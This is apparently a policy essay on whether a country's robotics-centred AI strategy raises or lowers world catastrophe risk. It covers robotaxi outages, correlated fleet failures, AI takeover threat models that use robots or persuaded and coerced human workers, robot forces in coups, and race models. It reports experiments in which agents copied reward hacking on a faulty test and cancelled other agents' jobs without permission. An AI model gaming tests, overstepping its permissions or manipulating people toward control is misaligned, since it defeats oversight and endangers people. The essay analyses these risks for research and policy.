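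In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one critic of Davidson argued that a lead of a few months could be enough for even a small country to outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. The critic reasoned that if superhuman AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, six months would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers abroad would still need months to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it would be obsolete.

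Davidson replied that other countries would have AI to help them copy, even if it wasn't the best. The leader would also need the cooperation of companies such as ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with a competitor. He conceded that copying might be too slow if the leader's AI improved fast enough. The disagreement depended largely on how soon factories could double in less than three months. Binder's estimates for today's production methods are all much slower than that, which favours Davidson and the country with the factories, unless AI quickly invents much better methods.

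Global industrial dominance is harder to achieve than overtaking one rival. Davidson argues that a country would need to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster. It would also have to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking profitable sales by its own companies. An alliance could reach the required share more easily, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output. China leads in robots but not in total output, so on this argument it would need either a much larger share or trading partners willing to help it.

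A robotics strategy could thus give a country a strong position in a later industrial race, but only if it can get AI nearly as good as the leader's. Without that AI, the country would still have many machines in its factories, but most would keep doing their current jobs.

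## What fleets of robots add to the harm AI could do

The reassuring argument also assumes that failures stay local, but two recent breakdowns of driverless taxis each stopped many cars at once.

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers spent nearly two hours in the stopped cars. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries. Apollo Go had over 1,000 cars in the city, so most of them may have kept running. ifeng Tech blamed a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that stopped each car where it was. Baidu had not published a cause by early September, according to the news site FintecDaily.

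On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The cars were programmed to handle dead traffic lights, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that they got past 7,000 of them. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Stalled cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters, including some on their way to the substation.

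It is sensible for one car to stop and check, but dangerous for hundreds to do it at once in a city already dealing with an emergency. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the same thing could happen in an earthquake or a flood. Although neither breakdown was close to a catastrophe, both had more than local effects.

### Accidents and catastrophes

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four categories: physical, informational, economic and social. Most of the harms they describe are everyday ones. The right-hand column below gives an example, for each category, of a harm that would be severe enough to count as a catastrophe.

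| Category | Everyday harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: deliberate and accidental injury | A humanoid puts a full glass on a tilted table | One fault or hostile command affects a whole fleet |
| Informational: lost privacy and misinformation | A home robot records a visitor without consent | A government uses millions of moving cameras to find and silence opponents |
| Economic: lost jobs, inequality and concentrated power | A warehouse lays off its pickers | The owners of robots no longer need anybody else's labour |
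| Social: bias, unclear liability, distrust and emotional dependence | A patrol robot treats people differently because of their skin colour | People have handed over so many tasks that they can't take them back |

Physical harm from robots becomes catastrophic only if many machines fail together or somebody directs them together. A country with a thousand separate robot accidents a year could treat them much as it treats road accidents, with better brakes, insurance and fines. Physical limits such as battery life also help, and Perlo and colleagues think these limits give designers some extra time to make robots safer.

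### When a million machines fail together

Suppose a country has a million robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing dangerously on any given day. On average, 100 fail each day. How far the number strays from that average depends on the correlation between the robots' failures, ρ, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if all the robots always fail together. With n robots and a daily failure chance of p, the standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is

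√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Average failures per day | Standard deviation | A typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | Between 70 and 130 failures on nearly every day |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | Mostly quiet days, and now and then a day with thousands of failures |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | No failures for about 27 years on average, then a million in one day |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation a hundred times larger. An inspector who looked only at average failure rates would rate all three fleets the same. The most dangerous fleet could also have the best record for a long time, because it has about a 69% chance of having no failures in its first ten years.

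Robots in a real fleet can fail together for several reasons. Besides sharing a model and a channel for software updates, they may depend on one cloud service, as the Wuhan cars seem to have done, or contain the same faulty part.

Security researchers worry most about the system that delivers software updates and about weaknesses that many robots share. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a 2025 paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an adversary. In its worst cases, a hostile state, or an AI system that nobody controls, takes over many robots at once. Perlo and colleagues add that safeguards designed for text or images alone may miss dangers that arise when a model turns both into movement.

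The RAND scenario needs AGI and large numbers of robots with good mobility, skilful hands and powerful on-board computers, and the two don't yet exist together. Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies properly applied them. Their recommendations include designing robots for particular jobs instead of for everything. This is close to a pure product-embedded strategy and the opposite of what China's and Japan's programmes for general robot models are funding. Vermeer and colleagues found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that a country could adopt without becoming less competitive.

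Shared updates also spread repairs. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it would improve the software in its whole fleet. A country that banned remote updates would protect its robots from hostile updates but leave every known fault in place until a technician visited. A trial on a few robots catches faults that appear within days of an update, but it is much less likely to catch a fault that appears only in a blackout, because those robots probably won't go through one during the trial.

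### Which catastrophes need robots

Robots make little difference to the danger from cyberattacks or from expert help with biological weapons. Cyberattacks take place on computers, and the person who gets help with a biological weapon does the physical work. A product-embedded strategy affects these two dangers mainly because the country builds fewer frontier models.

If people lost control of an AI system, it might do enormous damage through computers alone, but it would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips to keep running. AI Impacts argues that if everybody suddenly died in something like today's world, the AI would probably be doomed too, since people run the power plants. An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do their work.

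In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how long that would take. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems with enough mines, factories and robots to keep increasing their own numbers without any human work. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

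Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robot bodies. Cotra thinks robots lack intelligence more than they lack good hardware, in which case better AI would make existing machines useful. Lee doubts that today's robot hands are good enough, and thinks durability is a bigger problem, because a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying. Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. If every employee of the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, everyone else might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is so profitable, and that very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

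An AI system may not need to wait for robots, though, because it could pay people to work for it, or persuade, trick or threaten them into doing so. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online forum post, describes an AI that begins its takeover in one country with human cooperation, perhaps through a politician who takes its advice, and builds a large robot workforce only afterwards. Cotra and Lee agree that an AI population could sustain itself with human workers wearing cameras and earpieces well before it could do without people. Cotra suggests that thousands of workers might be enough alongside millions of robots, whereas Lee expects the number to be far higher, given all the mines, forests and telephone poles in the world.

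Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with this, but most might not know there was anything to refuse. An electrician, for example, repairs a substation for wages and rarely asks who ultimately benefits. The need for human labour therefore checks an AI takeover only if people notice what is happening while they can still stop work together. Robots weaken this check, and enough of them would remove it. This is also why Forethought expects faster growth in automated industry to bring forward the date when AI could overthrow humanity.

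The check might deter an AI that plans carefully and wants to survive, but it wouldn't deter one that misjudged its own needs, or a person who used AI to kill as many people as possible. So a world without robots could still suffer the worst catastrophe. Robots are needed mainly for a stable AI takeover, one that lasts after people stop cooperating.

### Soldiers and police who can't refuse

A would-be dictator has always needed other people to carry out orders. In Moscow in August 1991, elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers may refuse such orders because they have family in the crowd or fear a trial afterwards, but a robot has neither reason to refuse. If robots obey whoever holds the right passwords, a ruler who has those passwords no longer depends on soldiers being willing to fire.

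Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that fully autonomous military robots were not yet widely used in combat, although drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine were becoming more autonomous. They expect weaponised robots to spread and warn that political leaders could use fleets of them to suppress dissent or even carry out a coup.

Robot forces would still depend on technicians to repair the machines and programmers to maintain the software, and any of them could refuse. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers in a human army. If one technician could look after 50 robots, a force of 100,000 robots would need 2,000 technicians, whom a ruler could choose for their loyalty and pay very well.

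Engineers could also program robots to refuse certain orders, such as an order for police robots to fire on an unarmed crowd. This might even work better than relying on frightened young recruits to refuse. The safeguard would last only until someone replaced the software, so it matters who can approve updates. A country could require approval from a court or a parliamentary committee as well as the defence ministry, and let outside inspectors check which software the robots were running.

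A product-embedded strategy can be more dangerous than a general-model strategy on this route to catastrophe. A frontier model can help plan a coup and monitor the ruler's opponents, but it can't occupy a television station. A government that buys police and military robots gains the ability to do that, and Japan's interest in AI for policing and defence might eventually lead it to buy them. Warehouse robots are a smaller concern because they are slow, unarmed and easy to block, but a general-purpose humanoid would be easier to convert than a welding arm.

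### When nobody needs the workers

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to listen to people weakens, even if no AI system ever disobeys an order.

Robots matter here because physical work might otherwise keep its value. If language models replaced most office workers but couldn't unload a ship, dockworkers could still stop a country's trade by going on strike. Perlo and colleagues mention that the International Longshoremen's Association, an American dockworkers' union, recently succeeded in resisting port automation, though they consider such victories isolated. If robots could do the dockworkers' jobs, the union would have much less bargaining power.

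Japan wants robots for jobs that it can't find people to do, so at first few workers would lose a job to them. But the labour shortage also allows workers to ask for higher wages and better conditions, so robots that fill the shortage could reduce people's bargaining power without putting anyone out of work.

People would still have votes, savings and property, and a government could tax the owners of robots and share out the money. This protection depends on voters keeping those rights once the state no longer needs their work or taxes. Robot fleets grow slowly, which gives voters more time to secure these protections than a sudden advance in software would. Voters may not use that time, because robots cause this kind of harm by working well, without an accident to alarm anyone.

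### Whether many systems are safer than one

If a single shared model is dangerous, a country might use many separate ones instead. Drexler's case for AI services relies partly on this idea, since competing services are less likely to pursue one goal together. Three sets of experiments from October and November 2026 tested many software agents working side by side, and the results were worse than tests of single agents would suggest.

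*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and correct code would fail it. An agent could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, though its instructions forbade this. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among those that could see a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

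Catching cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated, even though the one they saw was nearly always labelled "rejected". Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

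The effect appeared only in some cases. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved to another problem. Vaid acknowledges that the record may have spread cheating simply by showing agents a method that worked.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that neglected safety even though they had no reason to cheat. A manager agent divided a job among eight coding agents, and the researchers compared the result with that of a single agent using the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was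 impossible to do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's.

Much of the difference came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would miss sick patients and to try to fix it. Across the five Claude models in the study, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. The size of the problem was hard to predict: when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, a team using the same Mythos model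 did only 3 points worse than a single agent.

Agents that work for different people have a further problem, which is that they have no common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with one shared agent in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, one agent serving everybody achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Agents running some other models often cancelled or cut back each other's jobs without permission. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

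Simple measures could close the gap here too. In a simulated clinic, clearer booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%. In the budget setting, a team leader helped groups of every size. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to appoint a leader when agents from different owners happen to meet.

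None of these experiments involved a robot. The results are most relevant to robots whose planners are language models. A welding arm doesn't read its neighbour's work, so it can't copy a shortcut from it. In a warehouse where several language-model robots share a log of finished jobs, one might record a fire exit as clear without checking it. If the computer accepted the entry and other robots' planners read it, Vaid's results suggest that some models would copy the shortcut. Srinivasan's suggest that a robot that saw boxes in front of the exit might leave them there because moving them was not its job. Delivery robots from rival companies waiting for one lift would be in much the same position as the agents sharing a budget.

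Robots that run copies of one model also don't act very independently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread themselves across shared resources to finish eight jobs. Groups using the model Sol finished an average of 5.12 jobs when all nine agents received the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each agent received a different number. The overall mix of choices was nearly the same in both cases, but agents in a group that shared a number were more likely to choose alike and get in each other's way. Google's Gemini showed a similar improvement, while Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever numbers it received.

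If a country buys a million robots from ten companies that all use one developer's model, a fault in that model could affect every robot, and robots from different companies could still coordinate badly. Using different models and separate update channels would do more to keep failures local than buying different brands, but someone would still have to be responsible for the safety of the whole fleet.

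### What product-safety law adds

Governments have regulated dangerous machines for a long time, which gives robots an advantage that software mostly lacks. Manufacturers often need certification before they can sell a machine, may have to pay if it injures someone, and can be forced to recall it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 covers emergency stops and requires that machines not act outside their defined task and movement space. Outside bodies check compliance for some machines. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company, usually the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself.

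A robot's failures are also easy to see. When a frontier model misbehaves inside a data centre, the only evidence may be in the company's own records. People in Wuhan could see the stopped taxis, and regulators reacted quickly. China suspended new robotaxi permits for several months (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). ifeng Tech reports that a draft mandatory standard, completed in June, would address one source of correlated failure directly by requiring driverless cars to cope safely on their own when they lose their connection or remote help fails.

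American, European and British rules still have large gaps, which Perlo and colleagues reviewed in 2025:

- Certification works best for machines with a clear place and purpose. A car stays on roads, but a humanoid might go into homes, shops and schools, and laboratories that test locks and materials aren't equipped to judge its behaviour.
- There are few reliable tests of what a robot can do, how well it resists jailbreaking, or whether it behaves in the real world as it did in simulation.
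- Rules on monitoring robots after sale are vague. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep safety data for a year, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months, and it is unclear who should be watching or able to intervene.
- Liability is uncertain when one company makes the body, another supplies the model, and the owner gives the instruction that leads to an injury.
- Hardly any rules address lost jobs, inequality or concentrated power, for robots or for software.

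More research funding would help with the tests. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper by campaigners seeking funds for such work, estimates that companies have raised over $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models, while dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". The campaigners have an interest in making the gap look wide, and their estimate doesn't count safety work inside companies, such as Google DeepMind's tests of its robot models.

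Even with these gaps filled, product law would protect people from accidents much better than from catastrophes. Liability deters a company from selling a robot that breaks someone's arm, because the company expects to pay. But a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst failures. Recalls work only if the manufacturer still controls its machines and wants to fix them. Neither liability nor recalls would protect citizens from a government that turns its own robots on them, since that government also runs the regulator.

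## Whether one country's choice changes the world's risk

A country could certify every robot and settle every liability question and still be in danger from AI built elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang stress in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state too. So whether a robotics strategy makes the world safer depends on how much danger the country was adding and what its rivals do once it stops.

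### Adding up the danger

One way to combine dangers from different years and countries is to add up their hazard rates. Let h be the hazard that one country's AI adds in one year, and let H be the sum of h over every country and every year. The chance of a catastrophe at some point is then

P = 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>

where e<sup>−H</sup> is the chance of getting through the whole period without one. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses this formula for a leading country and a follower. If the world's hazard is 2% a year from year 2 to year 12, H is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, so

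P = 1 − e<sup>−0.2</sup> ≈ 18.1%

All the hazards in this table are illustrative:

| Case | Risk by year 12 | Risk in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year from year 2 to year 12 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| The same ten dangerous years, starting five years later | 9.5% | 18.1% |
| The hazard halved to 1% a year, with no delay | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Five years later, with the delay used to cut the hazard to 1.5% a year | 7.2% | 13.9% |
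| A country that adds a tenth of the original hazard withdraws | 16.5% | 16.5% |

At year 12, deferring the risk and reducing it look the same. A government that had only delayed the risk by five years would have as good a record as one that had made AI twice as safe, and the difference would appear only over the next five years. So a decade without a catastrophe can't show by itself that a strategy worked. People would also need to know whether each year of advanced AI had become less dangerous.

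Deferring risk also has drawbacks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a pause in all science, which postpones the "time of perils" but also delays medical advances. A robotics strategy gives up less than such a pause, because robots are useful too.

The table assumes that the danger lasts ten years. If nobody found a way to end it, a hazard of 2% a year would produce a cumulative risk of 63% over 50 years, and a five-year delay would matter much less than a lower hazard.

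Delay can even add to the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up each month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Going slowly means spending more months with each generation of models, which is more dangerous if safety researchers learn nothing in that time.

In Gan's models, one year of safety research cuts all later hazard by about 64%, whereas in the table above five years cut it by only 25%. Gan chose the rate of learning in the models to match a forecasting group's judgment about what safety rules could achieve, rather than measuring it. A country that closes its frontier laboratory may also lose the safety researchers who worked there, and it would then be up to laboratories abroad to use the extra time.

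### How much one country can subtract

Even if one country adds a tenth of the hazard, which is a large share for a single country, its withdrawal lowers the total risk only from 18.1% to 16.5%. The reduction is even smaller when the rest of the world is more dangerous.

In an extreme case from Gan's two-country model, the follower is six months behind the leader, and both develop AI as fast as they can. The chance of catastrophe is 80%, and the follower's AI accounts for 13 of those percentage points. But if the follower dropped out, the risk would fall by only 5 points, to 75%, because in many of the cases where the follower's AI would have caused a catastrophe, the leader's AI would have caused one later anyway. In an otherwise safe world, the same amount of hazard would create a 20% risk, and removing it would eliminate all of that risk.

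The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate. Even if the numbers are smaller, a country gets more safety from withdrawing if others also restrain themselves.

### Whether rivals slow down

Withdrawal may have only a small direct effect, but it could also change how hard everyone else races. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a model of this by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each competitor's score is its capability minus the safety precautions it takes, and the highest score wins. Competitors therefore have a reason to cut precautions, which pushes the others to cut theirs too. The leader only has to beat the second-placed competitor, so if that competitor leaves, the leader can take more precautions and still win.

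Gan quantifies a similar effect among laboratories. In Gan's model, when three equal laboratories compete, each uses half of its computing power to make models more capable, and the risk is 75%. With two laboratories, each uses 11% and the risk is 53%. The model gives both cases the same total hazard if the laboratories work at the same pace, so the difference in risk comes entirely from less intense competition.

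Restraint by a competitor that stays in the race lowers the risk less. When one of the three laboratories cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as the same limit would bring if it bound all three. Most of that reduction comes from eliminating the restrained laboratory's own hazard. By the hazard formula, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not changed their research.

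A country that has given up general models for good is more like the missing third laboratory, while a country that might return to them is more like the restrained laboratory. A country with a robotics strategy can easily be in the second position, since its next government can reverse the strategy.

Rivals might also speed up. In Gan's model, when a rival slows down slightly, a laboratory slows down too if the prize for winning is large compared with what every laboratory keeps anyway, and speeds up if the prize is smaller. If the country with a tenth of the hazard withdraws, a rise of one ninth in everyone else's hazard is enough to undo the benefit and return the total risk to 18.1%. If everyone else's hazard instead fell by a tenth, the total risk would fall to 15.0%.

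Fear of catastrophe may not slow rivals either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a disaster would hurt every player equally, whoever caused it. The disaster affects a player's result by the same amount whether that player waits or goes ahead, so its severity doesn't affect the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who think falling behind is unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

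The race also may not be between countries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China as a justification. If so, a Chinese withdrawal would remove one of these companies' arguments against regulation, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would still want to beat each other.

### Time gained, or a race that was never on

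People who agree that China has concentrated on deployment draw different conclusions. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, is close to the view that this focus gains time. He compares the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. He sees the United States as chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI into factories, hospitals and schools. He wants both countries to focus on deployment first, and to pursue superintelligence together once they know better how to manage its risks.

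In the table's terms, Graylin hopes for deferral that people use to lower the hazard. In a stag hunt, a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing, but an American laboratory might well build superintelligence alone, and the danger would then reach China too. China's choice of robots, the hares in this analogy, therefore gains time only if the United States makes a similar choice.

Others think the race was misdescribed from the start. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. It also compares the roughly $2 billion that Z.ai has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. On this view, China never properly entered a race, and the main danger is that American policy, which was meant to win one,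 will start it. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the first line of the American AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China.

Good evidence about China's plans and spending supports this view, but the view is less widely shared than the number of articles suggests. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. It also describes the Chinese government's intentions up to early 2026, which could change.

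### The late switch

According to Transformer, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a 2024 essay that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually take AGI seriously. Some people worry that a country may follow a robotics strategy for years, see a rival pull far ahead, and then rush into general models with little time for safety.

As an illustration, suppose that the country with a tenth of the hazard would have added 0.2% a year for ten years. It stays out until year 7 instead, then hurries and adds 0.5% a year for five years:

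H = 0.18 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.205

P = 1 − e<sup>−0.205</sup> ≈ 18.5%

The world's total risk is slightly higher than if the country had never adopted a robotics strategy. A late start makes the world safer only if the country is not too reckless when it begins.

A strong industrial base would make a late switch to general models quicker, because a country could use much of the electricity, many of the engineers and many of the data centres that come with robot factories. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both countries pause for two years but keep adding computing power, a follower that then breaks the pause needs only 5.7 months, even though its AI is no more capable than before. A late starter would need longer to catch a leader that kept advancing. It would also need the right chips, and those inside robots are poor for training large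 models.

China's interest in general AI has become more open this autumn. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Even the robot makers are changing what they compete on. The Business Times' *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) describes an investment boom in AI that could make robots useful for more kinds of jobs. Some of the people who would carry out a switch already see robots as a path to AGI.

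The same month brought some evidence that a switch would not be reckless. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with people's expectations during an intelligence explosion and threaten human survival. The policy researcher Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though the article doesn't call for slowing down. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But there are few details, and a Euronews headline from the day before, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), suggests they are still far apart. A late switch now looks more likely than it did in 2025, but it might be less reckless than Aschenbrenner's readers would have expected.

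### Choosing tools out of self-interest

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that countries don't need to trust each other to avoid a race to AGI. He expects developers to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose no matter who finished first. He calls this a suicide race, unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He therefore thinks a government should stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AI to protect its citizens, just as it bans unsafe aircraft. It could still get most of the benefits of AI from AI tools. Once the United States and China had each done this, they would have a reason to press other countries to do the same.

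If Tegmark is right, a product-embedded strategy is good for a country even if no rival copies it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a related idea with two countries. A country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is small, a country gains little by winning, and a moratorium on superintelligence can suit both.

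This seems to contradict the model in which shared catastrophe cancels out. The two differ mainly on whether a country's own choice changes the danger. If a rival will build uncontrollable AI next year regardless, a government's restraint barely delays the disaster, and it will be strongly tempted to gamble on winning. If its restraint would remove half of the world's hazard, self-interest favours restraint. Tegmark's argument is therefore strongest for the United States and China, the two countries he mostly writes about, especially if they act at about the same time. One reader objected that "the only winning move" is agreement, not refusing to play.

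The argument also depends on how likely loss of control is. Another reader pointed out that people who fear permanent authoritarian rule more than runaway AI may still want their own side to race. Tegmark thinks AGI would currently add little to what tools can do. That claim is harder to accept now that frontier models are solving problems narrow systems can't, but only a very large benefit would justify a serious risk of losing control permanently.

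### Engineers, chips, open models and imports

After a country changes strategy, its researchers and the chips it would have bought can still contribute to the hazard abroad. Graylin says that China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. If Chinese laboratories stopped working on general models, many of their staff could probably find similar work elsewhere, and those who preferred to stay could build the large models that robots use. Chips are even easier to redirect. Factories can make only a limited number of advanced chips, so if one country stops buying them, its rivals may get more. According to Graylin, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, but Nvidia had sold none there by spring 2026 because Beijing required Chinese companies to seek approval. Nvidia could use that capacity to supply other customers, including American laboratories.

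How much risk moves this way is mostly guesswork, because it depends on what the receiving laboratory lacks. A laboratory short of experienced engineers would gain a lot if more arrived, but extra chips would add little at one short of electricity.

Anyone can download and run *open-weight models*, so they spread general AI, and no later policy can reverse that spread. Chinese developers release many of them. Graylin reports over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and more than 180,000 models that others have built from them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think it unlikely that the Chinese government will soon stop supporting open models, which bring goodwill and get foreign developers to build on Chinese technology. So a country can put most of its public money into robots while its companies supply general models to the world. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that open-weight AI makes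 it easier for terrorists to plan attacks, and those attacks would count towards H wherever they took place.

Open releases could also weaken the race, but those that are some months behind the best American models probably do more to help countries and groups further back than to slow the leaders. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow down to the pace that suited them all. Real releases, however, arrive late, leave out some of the research and reach foreign rivals too. In Gan's two-country model, the follower gets 81% of its early progress from the leader's knowledge.

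A country whose robots run on imported frontier models contributes to the AI race indirectly. It trains nothing dangerous itself, but it pays a foreign laboratory and makes winning the race more valuable. In Gan's model of three laboratories, the prize for leading accounts for half of the industry's final value. If it accounted for only a quarter, the risk would fall from 75% to 49%. One country's robots would change the prize by far less than that. Still, running the fleet on small domestic models instead of rented frontier planners would take some money out of the race.

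### A large power and a middle power

The direct effect of withdrawing depends heavily on a country's size. If the world's original hazard is again 2% a year for ten years, and nobody reacts:

| Share of the hazard that the country adds | Risk if it withdraws |
|---|---|
| Half | 9.5% |
| A tenth | 16.5% |
| A hundredth | 18.0% |

The United States, which hosts most of the leading laboratories, is the only country that could plausibly be near the top row today. It would also have the most complicated effect on its rivals. In one of Gan's cases, the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling and uses the spare computing power for safety. Its own risk falls from 75% to 65%, but the world's rises from 80% to 97%. The world's risk rises because the leader slows down late, when models are most capable, and the follower almost catches up, so two very dangerous programmes run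 at the same time for longer.

A 12-month pause with extra safety research does much better, lowering the world's risk to 29%. But this assumes that the danger from the follower ends when the leader finishes, perhaps because the leader's AI protects everyone. If the follower continues until it also finishes, the same pause leaves the risk at 94%, compared with 99% in a full race. A leading country that stops while the other continues may therefore have mostly deferred the catastrophe.

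China has less direct influence on the world's risk than the United States, but it can affect that risk in more ways than most countries can. Its withdrawal from the AI race could make American policy less urgent, but terrorists could use its open models, and its factories could help it rejoin the race suddenly. The net effect could be to raise or lower the risk, and it depends more on whether the withdrawal is lasting and visible than on how many robots China builds.

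Japan has no frontier developer to withdraw from the race, so it probably belongs near the bottom row or below it. If it spent Noetra's one trillion yen on a general language model instead, the world would have another capable model, probably some way behind the best, and OpenAI wouldn't change its pace in response. A late switch to general models by Japan would also matter less than one by China, because Japan would start with fewer chips and less experience with large models.

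Japan can still influence the hazard that other countries add. Suppose its safety researchers found a method that made everybody's frontier models 5% less dangerous. The world's risk would fall from 18.1% to 17.3%, about five times the reduction from removing 1% of the hazard. Gan's results suggest that spreading safety knowledge matters a great deal. In the case where a leader's pause left the risk at 94%, the risk falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. Japan's AI Safety Institute could contribute to this work without Japan building a frontier model, if foreign developers gave it access to theirs.

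As a large buyer of robot planners, Japan could also refuse models that hadn't passed its tests. A developer might ignore one such customer but would find it harder to ignore Japan, South Korea and the European Union together. If Japan installs whatever planner works best, its robotics strategy will barely change the world's risk but will leave its own people more exposed, because a failure in an American data centre could affect robots in Japanese hospitals.
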